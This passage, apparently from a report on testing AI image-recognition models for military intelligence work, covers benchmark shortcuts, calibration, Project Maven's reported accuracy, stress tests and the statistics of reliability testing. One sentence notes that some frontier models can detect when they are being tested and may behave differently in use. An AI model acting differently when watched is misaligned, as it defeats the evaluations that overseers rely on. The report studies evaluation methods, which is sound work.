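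ReXVQA is a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the benchmark's public training questions, about 573,000 of them, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it outscored every large multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. A top score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model can read an X-ray, because the wording contains enough clues to earn one. The result does not show that the other models ignored the X-rays, since the small model had the advantage of training on many questions written in the same way.

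### Can a benchmark require the image?

One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of each benchmark remained. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% when only the remaining questions were counted.

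The 15.4% score is below the 20% that blind guessing would give, which suggests that the filter caused part of the fall. It deletes the questions whose text points to the right answer and keeps those whose text points to a wrong one. A model that relied on text alone, and always gave the same answer to the same question, would score zero on the remainder. On MMMU-Pro, the academic benchmark from the previous section, the same three models scored between 67% and 73% on the 428 questions that remained after filtering. None of them had answered any of those questions correctly without the image, so this is strong evidence that they do use pictures. Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but argue that an ordinary benchmark score cannot show how much the models use them.

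Other teams filter items while they build the benchmark. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a claim from a scientific paper agrees with a figure and its caption. For the medical part, the team discarded every claim that a model could verify from the caption alone. When they tested models with the figure or the caption removed, they found that the two inputs contributed separately to accuracy.

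This kind of filter removes only the questions that the filtering model could answer without images, and a later model may be able to answer more. MMMU-Pro also excludes questions that text-only models could answer when it was built, yet GPT-5.1 got 48% of the benchmark right without images. An agency that builds its own test from satellite images should therefore repeat the ablation with each model it considers buying, and keep the questions off the public internet so that they don't end up in training data.

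### Why training lets a model ignore the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. In training, the model receives a question, an image and the right answer. The software adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images:

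- lowest loss when ignoring images − lowest loss overall = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is what remains once they also have the image. The difference is the information the image adds.

Suppose the image always shows whether a vehicle is a launcher or a truck. If the wording of the question leaves the two equally likely, the image adds one bit of information, and a model that ignores it will be right only half the time. The image adds only 0.29 bits if the wording already makes one answer 95% likely. A model that ignores images can then be right 95% of the time, so training does little to make it use them.

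Across the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues used, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. They point out that such figures do not directly measure the information in the equation. The proof shows that a model could come close to the lowest loss while ignoring the image, but not that any particular model does.

They also observe that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not depend on how the model responds to one. They suggest that when an image is missing, the model answers as if it had received the most likely image for the question. People tend to collect pictures of noteworthy things, which would explain why models so often reported disease when medical images were missing. By the same reasoning, a model missing a satellite image might be more likely to report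 a launcher than a bare field, though none of these teams tested that.

Ahmed and colleagues try to fix both problems in two stages. They first train the part of the model that passes image features to the language model, so that it matches each question with its own image rather than with other images. They then show the model each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. For the last three, the correct response is to decline. They applied this to 10 open models in 15 training runs and tested them on 1,000 new questions. The models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 3% to 18% afterwards.

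The results support the second explanation better than the first. When the team trained a model on the exact contrast between right and wrong images that their theorem covers, mirages stayed near the original level. The first stage of their published method uses a different version of this contrast. The reduction in mirages came from the examples with blank and wrong images.

Blank images stopped causing mirages. Most of the remaining mirages came from images of the right type but the wrong subject, such as another patient's X-ray. A military equivalent would be a picture of a neighboring tree line. The measurement is also least certain for these images, since two people who checked a sample of the verdicts disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 cases with blank images.

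Retraining also makes the models sometimes decline to answer when the image is good. In four training runs of one model that differed only in their random starting point, the rate of such refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. At the upper end, an analyst would lose a quarter of her usable images. Testers need to measure unnecessary refusals alongside mirages, on the exact version of the model they plan to deploy.

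### Missing sensors and misleading sensors

The equation works for any pair of inputs. If a camera image replaces the question and a radar return replaces the picture, it gives how much ignoring the radar raises the lowest achievable loss. In data collected on clear days, the camera image is nearly always enough to identify a vehicle, and the radar adds little. A sensor fusion model trained on those data can come close to the lowest loss while hardly using the radar, and it will score well on test images from the same days. When cloud covers the site, the model has to rely on the radar, which its training did little to teach it to use.

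*Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an input can fail. In an availability shift, the input is missing because a sensor has failed, a link has broken or a privacy rule forbids its use. In a reliability shift, the input arrives, but noise, blur or interference has damaged it. The paper describes a missing input as more disruptive because the model can no longer combine its inputs in the usual way, but a damaged input may be more dangerous for an analyst.

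The invented odds from the first section (1 to 50, times 20 for a launcher-like image and times 10 for a launcher-like radar return) show why. Suppose that the vehicle really is a launcher, and that haze can blur its outline until it resembles an ordinary truck:

| State of the image | How the model treats the image | Odds of a launcher | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Counts it fully | 1/50 × 20 × 10 = 4 | 80% |
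| Missing | Leaves it out | 1/50 × 10 = 0.2 | 17% |
| Hazy | Leaves it out | 1/50 × 10 = 0.2 | 17% |
| Hazy | Counts it fully, as evidence of a truck | 1/50 × 1/20 × 10 = 0.01 | 1% |

At 17% the analyst might ask for another radar pass, but at 1% she would probably drop the launcher from her list. A neural network learns in training how far to rely on each sensor, rather than multiplying explicit factors like these. How far it relies on a sensor depends on how good that sensor was in the training data. If the camera was usually clear, the model may go on relying on it in haze.

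Li and colleagues propose a model that adjusts itself during use. It makes one prediction from each input and another from the combination. When the predictions disagree, it estimates which input is worse and corrects that one. If an input is missing, the model estimates the combined features from earlier cases in which both inputs arrived. This may let a model built for two sensors keep running on one. But the estimate comes entirely from the remaining sensor and past averages, so it adds no new evidence about the vehicle. The comparison also fails when both inputs are wrong in the same way, because the predictions then agree. And because the model keeps adjusting itself in the field, it soon differs somewhat from the version the testers examined.

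The experiments by Gu, Asadi, Ahmed and their colleagues all used images with text, so their percentages don't transfer to a model that combines a camera with radar or infrared. Testers have to measure that model directly, but they can use the same three methods with little change: removing each sensor in turn, degrading one in steps while the other stays clean, and pairing a camera image from one place with a radar return from another. The most useful comparison is between the combined model and the better single sensor under the same conditions. If radar alone identifies 75% of vehicles under cloud and the combined model identifies 60% (both figures are invented), the camera is making the system worse, and operators would do better to switch it off.

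Testers should also remove an input the way it would disappear in use. If the software fills a missing radar return with zeros, the model may treat the zeros as a real measurement of ground that reflects nothing, and so treat a radar failure as evidence that no vehicle is there.

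## How well do test scores predict performance in the field?

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a trial in which an experimental target-recognition program became much less accurate when the sensor and viewing angle changed, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on the second sensor's data at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence stayed at about 90%.

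These are a speaker's rough figures, given without the number of images tested. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the trial doesn't show which change caused the drop in accuracy. Testers could find out by changing one at a time. The trial is too old to reveal much about the accuracy of current detectors, but testers still have to check for the fault it exposed, which is that the detector remained confident when its accuracy collapsed.

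### Why confidence can stay high when accuracy falls

To check calibration, testers group a model's answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of each group that was right. For the program Simpson described, the gap was about 65 percentage points. A common summary is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

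Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 88% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 points.

A typical detector calculates a score for each class it was trained to recognize, then rescales the scores so that they add up to 100%. This calculation does not measure how far the new image differs from the training images. A missile seen from overhead may resemble one of the classes only slightly more than the others, and the rescaling can still give that class a confidence of 90%. Developers can correct overconfidence by adjusting the rescaling until confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. The correction applies to images like those, so testers have to check it again when the sensor or region changes.

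Miscalibration also makes it risky for an analyst to save time by checking by hand only the labels with less than 80% confidence, because many errors may have higher confidence. With Simpson's program, she would have missed many of the wrong labels.

Simpson blamed the training data, and Defense One explained why better data are hard to get. Armed forces may have many images from one viewpoint and very few from any other, and they can't photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side the way a car company can photograph pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, which may not resemble real ones closely enough.

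### What is public about Maven's accuracy

The published figures for Project Maven are few, old and hard to compare. Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to label video from ScanEagle drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came mainly from deserts, and its success rate fell in other surroundings.

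A model's score depends on what it has to tell apart, so the difference between 80% and 60% doesn't mean that Maven got worse. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described an early model that the military had wanted to use to distinguish men, women and children in drone video. Microsoft found such subclasses too hard to separate, since the difference could come down to three pixels, and reduced the model to two classes, people and vehicles. A model with two classes can easily outscore one with 38 while giving the analyst much less information.

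The comparison with human analysts also seems to use only hit rates, which don't measure false alarms, and it doesn't account for how many images each can review. Analysts with time to review images containing 100 launchers would find 84 of them, while Maven would find 600 if it could process images containing 1,000. Someone would also have to rule out an unknown number of crane carriers that Maven had mistaken for launchers.

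Manson also said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that models previously used in the desert were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when the US began helping Ukraine find Russian forces in February 2022. The team collected more satellite images and pressed its contractors to retrain the models overnight. After they were trained on the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv, the models began to find things. Sources told Manson that the US could later identify Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. Her account is encouraging about how quickly developers can adapt a model, but she gave no accuracy figures from before or after the retraining.

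More recent claims are more favourable and less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran much of Maven, lists among the programme's achievements in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models now "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, argues in *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) that the technology for automating imagery analysis is mature and that institutions have failed to adopt it. SCSP bases this on two functions, detecting changes from a known baseline and monitoring objects over time. Both could work well at a familiar airfield even if models still identified strange vehicles in snowy forests poorly, so the optimistic claims don't necessarily conflict with the 2024 figures.

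The NGA probably has better data on model performance than it publishes. It runs an accreditation scheme with criteria for the accuracy, reliability and security of imagery models, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. But the unpublished data would mostly be test results. Accuracy in operations is harder to establish because someone has to find out afterwards what each object was.

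Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence in the record of US strikes that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A companion analysis of early military AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reached the same conclusion. The rise in civilian deaths doesn't show that the software caused it, since the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time. But it does make the claim that AI made strikes more precise hard to accept without evidence.

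### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Suppose developers train ten launcher detectors on the same desert images, varying only the random starting point of each training run. All ten score 95% on desert images held back from training, but their scores on images of snow range from 55% to 85% (the figures are invented).

Detectors with the same test score can perform differently in the field because the training images allow more than one way of getting the right answer. A detector can reach 95% in the desert by relying on either the launcher's outline or its shadow, and chance determines which one it learns. Detectors that learned the shadow do badly in snow. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification, because the training data and the held-back test do not specify which solution the developers need.

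A larger desert test won't help the buyer choose, because it will only show more precisely that the ten detectors are equally good in the desert. A stress test, such as removing the shadows from the images, might reveal differences between them. Underspecification also matters when developers retrain a detector. Even if the new version scores 95% again, it may have learned a different solution from the version that passed the stress tests.

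Held-back scores are still some guide to performance elsewhere. Across many image datasets, researchers have found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too, probably because whatever makes a model better at recognising objects helps with both. The satellite-image results of Min and colleagues, discussed earlier, partly follow this pattern. In seven of the ten possible pairs among five of their models, the model that answered more questions correctly with clean inputs also did so with simulated cloud and reworded questions. GeoChat, which ranked third of the five on clean inputs and last on disturbed ones, accounts for two of the three exceptions.

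Test rankings tend not to hold in the field when models have similar scores, because random variation can then determine the order. The ranking can also reverse. If detectors differ mainly in how heavily they rely on shadows, those that rely on them most may score highest in the desert and lowest in the snow.

Where the pattern does hold, test scores show how the models will rank in the field, but not how accurate any of them will be. Suppose detectors that are 90% accurate in the desert are typically 70% accurate in forest, and those that are 95% accurate in the desert are typically 78% accurate in forest. The second group is better in both places, but a commander who expects its 5% error rate to hold in forest will get 22%, more than four times as many errors. To work out how desert and forest accuracy are related, testers need labelled forest images and several models to try on them.

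### Do stress tests predict real shifts?

If labelled images from the new conditions are scarce, testers can alter the images they have. Researchers can check whether the results predict performance only where real data from those conditions exist for comparison. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with medical images in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*.

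Their method generates an image of what a patient's chest X-ray would have looked like if, for example, another make of scanner had taken it. They first trained a generative model on X-rays labelled with the scanner and the patient's recorded sex. The software converts the original X-ray into numbers that describe it, changes only the scanner label, and turns the result back into an image. The patient's anatomy should therefore stay largely the same while the look of the image changes.

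The team then trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using X-rays from only one make of scanner or from patients of only one sex. They tested each classifier on generated images, on familiar images with simple alterations such as blur or higher contrast, and on real images from the other scanner or sex. They matched the real images to the familiar ones by age group and by the share of patients with pneumonia, so that neither would explain a difference in accuracy. In a second experiment, classifiers sorted mammograms into four categories of breast density.

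A good stress test should show a rise or fall in performance where the real images do. These were the results, where a correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and real changes lined up perfectly:

| Real change | Results compared | Generated images had the right direction | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (chest X-ray) | 18 | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
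| Recorded sex (chest X-ray) | 18 | 83% | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Both (chest X-ray) | 36 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Scanner (mammogram) | 27 | 96% | 0.69 | lower |

The 83% is a rough figure because it represents 15 of 18 results, from classifiers that share designs and test images. The scanner result for chest X-rays is the most impressive. Switching scanners lowered performance in one direction and raised it in the other, and the generated images reproduced both changes. A tester who assumed that any unfamiliar scanner would lower performance would have been wrong about half the time. The same assumption would have done well on the mammograms, where real performance generally fell, so the 96% there is less impressive.

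The size of the change was harder to predict. Tests on the generated images underestimated the loss in performance on mammograms. For one scanner, their average error was 0.031, compared with 0.033 for the best simple alteration, on a performance scale from 0 to 1. For another scanner, most of the simple alterations had smaller errors than the generated images.

A buyer usually wants to know which of several models will do best after a particular change, and the evidence on this is mixed. Stammel and colleagues report Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the chest X-ray scanners, tau was 0.49, which means about 114 of the 153 pairs formed by 18 results were in the right order. However, 81 of the pairs compare a result from one direction of the scanner switch with a result from the other, and those are easy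 to order if performance fell in one direction and rose in the other. If the ranking based on generated images had all 81 in the right order, it had only about 33 of the remaining 72 right, which is no better than chance. For recorded sex, tau was 0.70, and the same arithmetic gives at least 49 of 72, or 68%. So the method may be better at predicting how a new scanner will affect models in general than at choosing between them.

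Simple alterations may predict field performance better than these results suggest. The team used five, each at one strength, and had already trained the classifiers on images with altered colours and blur. Testing many alterations and strengths, as *VLM-RobustBench* does, might have given a closer prediction. But the results count against treating a model's resistance to blur and contrast changes as evidence that it will cope with a new sensor.

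An agency could try the same approach with satellites. It would need many images from the new satellite to train the generator, though the launchers in them wouldn't have to be labelled. It would still need some labelled real images to check whether test scores on the generated images predict performance on real ones. The approach can't help with a sensor that has not yet produced images. A move from desert to forest is also a much bigger change than a new scanner, because the generator would have to produce the trees, shadows and civilian traffic. Stammel and colleagues limit their claim to specific shifts represented in the generator's training data.

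### Other reasons a good score can mislead

A test score can also overstate performance in the field because the model may have seen the test questions in training. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data, and the model gets 98% of those right but only 70% of the rest. Its score will be 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 70 = 78.4%, about 8 points higher than its accuracy on new questions. Testers can look for this by comparing the model's scores on questions written before and after the developers collected the training data, provided the two sets are equally hard. Some frontier models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently in use.

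Sometimes a test measures a different task from the one the mission requires. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A vehicle-detection benchmark would count Maven's output as correct because there was a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it.

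The choice of what to score can also mislead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported on an Air Force experiment in which an algorithm drew up a plan of attack in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. But some of the algorithm's plans would not have worked, such as those that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A test that counted only plans per hour would have scored the algorithm far above the person despite these errors.

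A model can also pass its own test but fail as part of a larger system. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time, the data link delivers 90% of images before the target moves, and the software converts 98% of positions correctly. If these failures are independent, the whole system succeeds about 84% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98). The general in charge of the Air Force's battle network told the same conference that incompatible data formats were among his toughest problems.

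Manson told Bateman in an interview that developers adapted Maven's models, which they had built for tasks such as finding tanks in satellite images, to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. The models sometimes recognised a destroyer, but the effort largely failed because each type of drone needed its own integration work, the algorithms arrived late, and some drone makers preferred their own.

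The other example is an accident during the testing of an autonomous boat. While another boat was towing it out to sea, it accidentally switched into autonomous mode, turned, and threw the captain of the towing boat into the water. The testers stopped the trial and drew up safety procedures. No test of the boat's image recognition could have found this fault, because it lay in the switch between modes. Trials exist to find such faults, so the finished boat may still be safe, but it needs another trial after the repair, with the tow included.

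### Proposals for mission-specific benchmarks

If general benchmarks poorly predict performance in military use, one remedy is to build benchmarks from military tasks, but few public ones exist. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counted 54 benchmarking studies of language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025, of which about 2% concerned defence. Most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search of a public repository, so it misses classified work, but it suggests how little outside researchers can check.

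CSIS proposes a shared Defense Benchmarking Suite, in which universities, companies and government would build tests around realistic tasks and degraded conditions. The proposal's most useful idea is the uplift study, in which people do the same task with and without the AI. If analysts found 84% of launchers on their own but 80% with a model's help, because they accepted some of its mistakes, the model would be making them worse at the task. Testing the model alone would not show this. CSIS also wants testers to measure whether a model changes its confidence when new information arrives, which the model in the Air Force trial failed to do.

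In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, recommends that the Pentagon test models itself before it awards a contract. Current pilot schemes leave much of this work to vendors. The group proposes separate benchmarks for different theatres, such as Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and for different jobs, such as identifying objects in satellite images. The tests would include hostile inputs, delays and teams of people working with the model. A central repository would hold the benchmarks and results. Testers would repeat the tests after deployment because accuracy can drift, though there is no agreement on how often, according to the memo.

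Theatre-specific tests would address the problem that Maven's desert training exposed. A buyer could check a model's score in snow before sending it to Ukraine. But testers can build these tests only from images they have or can generate, which may not include new camouflage or a launcher that nobody has photographed. They would also have to guess how often each condition will occur, which heavily affects the overall error rate.

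Contractors who can see the questions in a shared repository can train on them, and an opponent who obtains them can learn what the tests leave out. If the Pentagon keeps the questions secret, outsiders can't check whether the tests are any good. The Pentagon could publish the method and a few examples while regularly replacing the secret questions, but that costs more and makes scores from different years harder to compare.

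Under either proposal, testers still need to check whether a higher benchmark score means better performance in the field. That requires several models, their scores, and a record of how often each was right in operations under similar conditions. Stammel and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they had thousands of real X-rays with known diagnoses. There is no public equivalent for Maven. Without one, a buyer can reasonably reject a model that does badly on a mission benchmark, but has little basis for converting a score of 90% into an expected error rate in a war.

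## How many successful tests would show that a system is reliable enough?

Suppose testers had images drawn at random from the conditions of the campaign, each with a known right answer, which Maven's buyers seem to lack. They would still have to decide how many images the detector must get right before a commander can rely on it. That number depends on how low a failure rate they want to show.

### The zero-failure bound

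If a detector fails on a share p of images, it gets any one image right with probability 1 − p, and n independent images in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A detector that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance of getting 30 in a row right, but slightly less than a 5% chance of getting 299 right. To turn a run of n successes into a limit on the failure rate, testers look for the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

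(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate above which the chance of seeing no failures in the test would have been below 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

Any failure during the test raises the number of trials needed:

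| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 6,300 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

Before they start, testers have to decide how many failures they will accept. Suppose they plan to test 299 images, but extend the test to 473 if they see one failure and pass the detector if there are no more. A detector that fails 1% of the time then has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Repeated attempts raise the chance more. If a supplier submits five such detectors, there is about a 22% chance that at least one gets through 299 new images without a failure.

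A short test also rejects many good detectors. A detector that fails on 0.5% of images has half the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 images. Testers who want to avoid rejecting such detectors need a longer test that allows some failures.

Testers need to count misses and false alarms separately. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of launchers, they need 299 images of launchers. With one launcher for every 50 other long vehicles, as in the earlier invented example, a random sample would need about 15,000 vehicles to include that many. Someone also has to establish what each object really was. At one minute per image, which is optimistic, checking 3 million images would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work for one person.

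### One failure in a billion hours

For some equipment, one failure in a million is far too many. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit.

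Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion for an observer with no prior opinion about a system's reliability. On their assumptions, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An even chance of surviving another billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

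The same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examined ways to shorten the test. Its example requirement is ten times as strict, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A unit that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

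Another way to estimate reliability is to fix faults as they appear and extend the trend in the failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli considered, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs show up early, and the rare ones that remain take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system, where raising the average time to the next failure 3.7-fold took almost 12 times as much total testing.

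Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would expect if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for every version. Testing for independence is as slow as testing for reliability. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two versions fail together a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and a 100-year test would probably not reveal it. The same problem arises if an agency has a second model check the first one's results on launchers, because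 the same snow may hide a vehicle from both.

The arithmetic still holds. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testing may still support more modest claims. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written from Britain's defence laboratory, argues that testers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Testing is easiest when a system receives few inputs in use but testers can run many quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives one input a day and testers can run ten a second, their million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years. They add that checking each answer often takes longer than producing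 it, which is certainly true of images.

A launcher detector fails far more often than once in a billion, so testers can run enough trials to show an error rate of 1%, or perhaps 0.1%. The 1993 arguments apply to its rarest and most serious errors, such as labelling an ambulance as a launcher, if the commander needs assurance that these happen less than once in a million images.

Road vehicles fall between these cases. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common, so showing the same for injuries would take about 4 million miles without one,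 which the same fleet could drive in about two months.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it takes to measure a failure rate, rather than show that it is below a limit. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 failures, however common failures are. If deaths occurred at the same rate as with human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. A safer car would need more miles because it would have fewer accidents to count. A detector that fails on 1% of images would need about 9,600 images.

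### When the campaign has more snow than the test

All these numbers assume that the test images come from the operational profile. As with the desert and forest images in the first section, a different mix of conditions changes the overall failure rate. A detector that fails on 2% of images in clear weather and 30% in snow (invented figures) has a rate of 4.8% in a test with 10% snow and 18.8% in a campaign with 60%. If the testers recorded the weather in each image, they can reweight their results for any campaign:

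overall failure rate = sum over conditions of (share of the campaign × failure rate in that condition)

Reweighting also changes what a run of successes can show. Suppose another detector gets 300 images right, 30 of them in snow. For the mix of weather in the test, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%. But 30 successes in snow are consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5% there. In the snowy campaign, the detector could fail on up to 0.6 × 9.5 = 5.7% of all images, even if it never failed in clear weather. To lower the limit for snow to 1%, the testers would need 299 successes in snow.

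The number of test images grows quickly when testers want the same assurance for every combination of conditions. Three kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and five sensors make 60 combinations, and testing each with 299 images requires 17,940 in total.

Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. It goes wrong if "snow" meant light snow on open ground in the test but means deep snow in forests in the campaign. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could use a program's results in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to compare the demands each made on it. Reweighting avoids this problem only if the environments differ in no important way except the mix of conditions that testers have recorded.

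### What 3,000 images from 100 flights are worth

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Images from one drone flight share the same weather, camera and stretch of ground, and many may show the same vehicle. If the detector fails on one of them, it will probably fail on others. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent images would carry the same information:

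effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number from each flight, and r is the correlation between results within a flight. Suppose a detector is tested on 3,000 images, 30 from each of 100 flights, and the correlation is 0.2 (an invented value). The effective number of images is then 3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 3,000 ÷ 6.8, or about 441. If the detector gets all 3,000 right, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.7%, compared with 0.1% if the images were independent.

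Adding more images from the same flights would help little, because at this correlation images from 100 flights can never provide more information than 500 independent images. Spreading the same 3,000 images over 1,000 flights would help much more, making them equivalent to about 2,143 independent images.

Choosing the correlation, r, is the difficult part, because a test in which the detector never fails can't show whether its failures cluster. Testers then have to take r from earlier trials or guess. The formula is also approximate here, because statisticians derived it for estimating averages, not for runs without failures.

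Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that independence is at best approximate for software that checks a car's decisions, because successive checks may be linked. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats the chance that one failure follows another as a separate unknown. This is more realistic than assuming independence, but testers then need evidence about two quantities.

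### Why a search for failures gives the wrong rate

As the first section explained, the failure rate on inputs chosen for being difficult can't be taken as the system's overall failure rate. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the error can be. It compared 15 methods of picking 50 to 200 inputs from a large pool when labeling the whole pool is too expensive.

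DSA, the method that found the most failures in classifiers, picks the inputs most unfamiliar to the network compared with its training data. It found an average of 105 mistakes in selections that averaged 125 inputs, while random selection found about 16. But the models' accuracy on DSA's selections differed from their accuracy on the whole pool by an average of 73 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for random selection. One network read handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy, but a tester who relied on DSA's selection would have estimated its accuracy at about 48%.

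Zhang and colleagues used small networks that sort digits, film reviews and Android apps, so the exact figures don't apply to a vision-language model, though the cause of the error does. The failures that a method like DSA finds also aren't necessarily the best examples for retraining. Retraining on DSA's selections lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on average, while the best method raised it by 4.4 points.

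Four of the methods were designed to estimate accuracy, and none of them beat random selection on average. That result may understate how well some of them work, because Zhang and colleagues used the uncorrected accuracy on the selected inputs. Testers can oversample difficult cases and still get a fair estimate if they correct for it. In an invented example, a detector is unsure about 10% of images. Testers label 500 of these and find 100 failures, then label 500 of the others and find 5. The uncorrected failure rate is 10.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the whole pool gives a fair estimate of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. The correction works only if testers know how likely they were to pick each image. A team that tries whatever looks promising, and then tries more of what worked, doesn't know those probabilities and can't make the correction.

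### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

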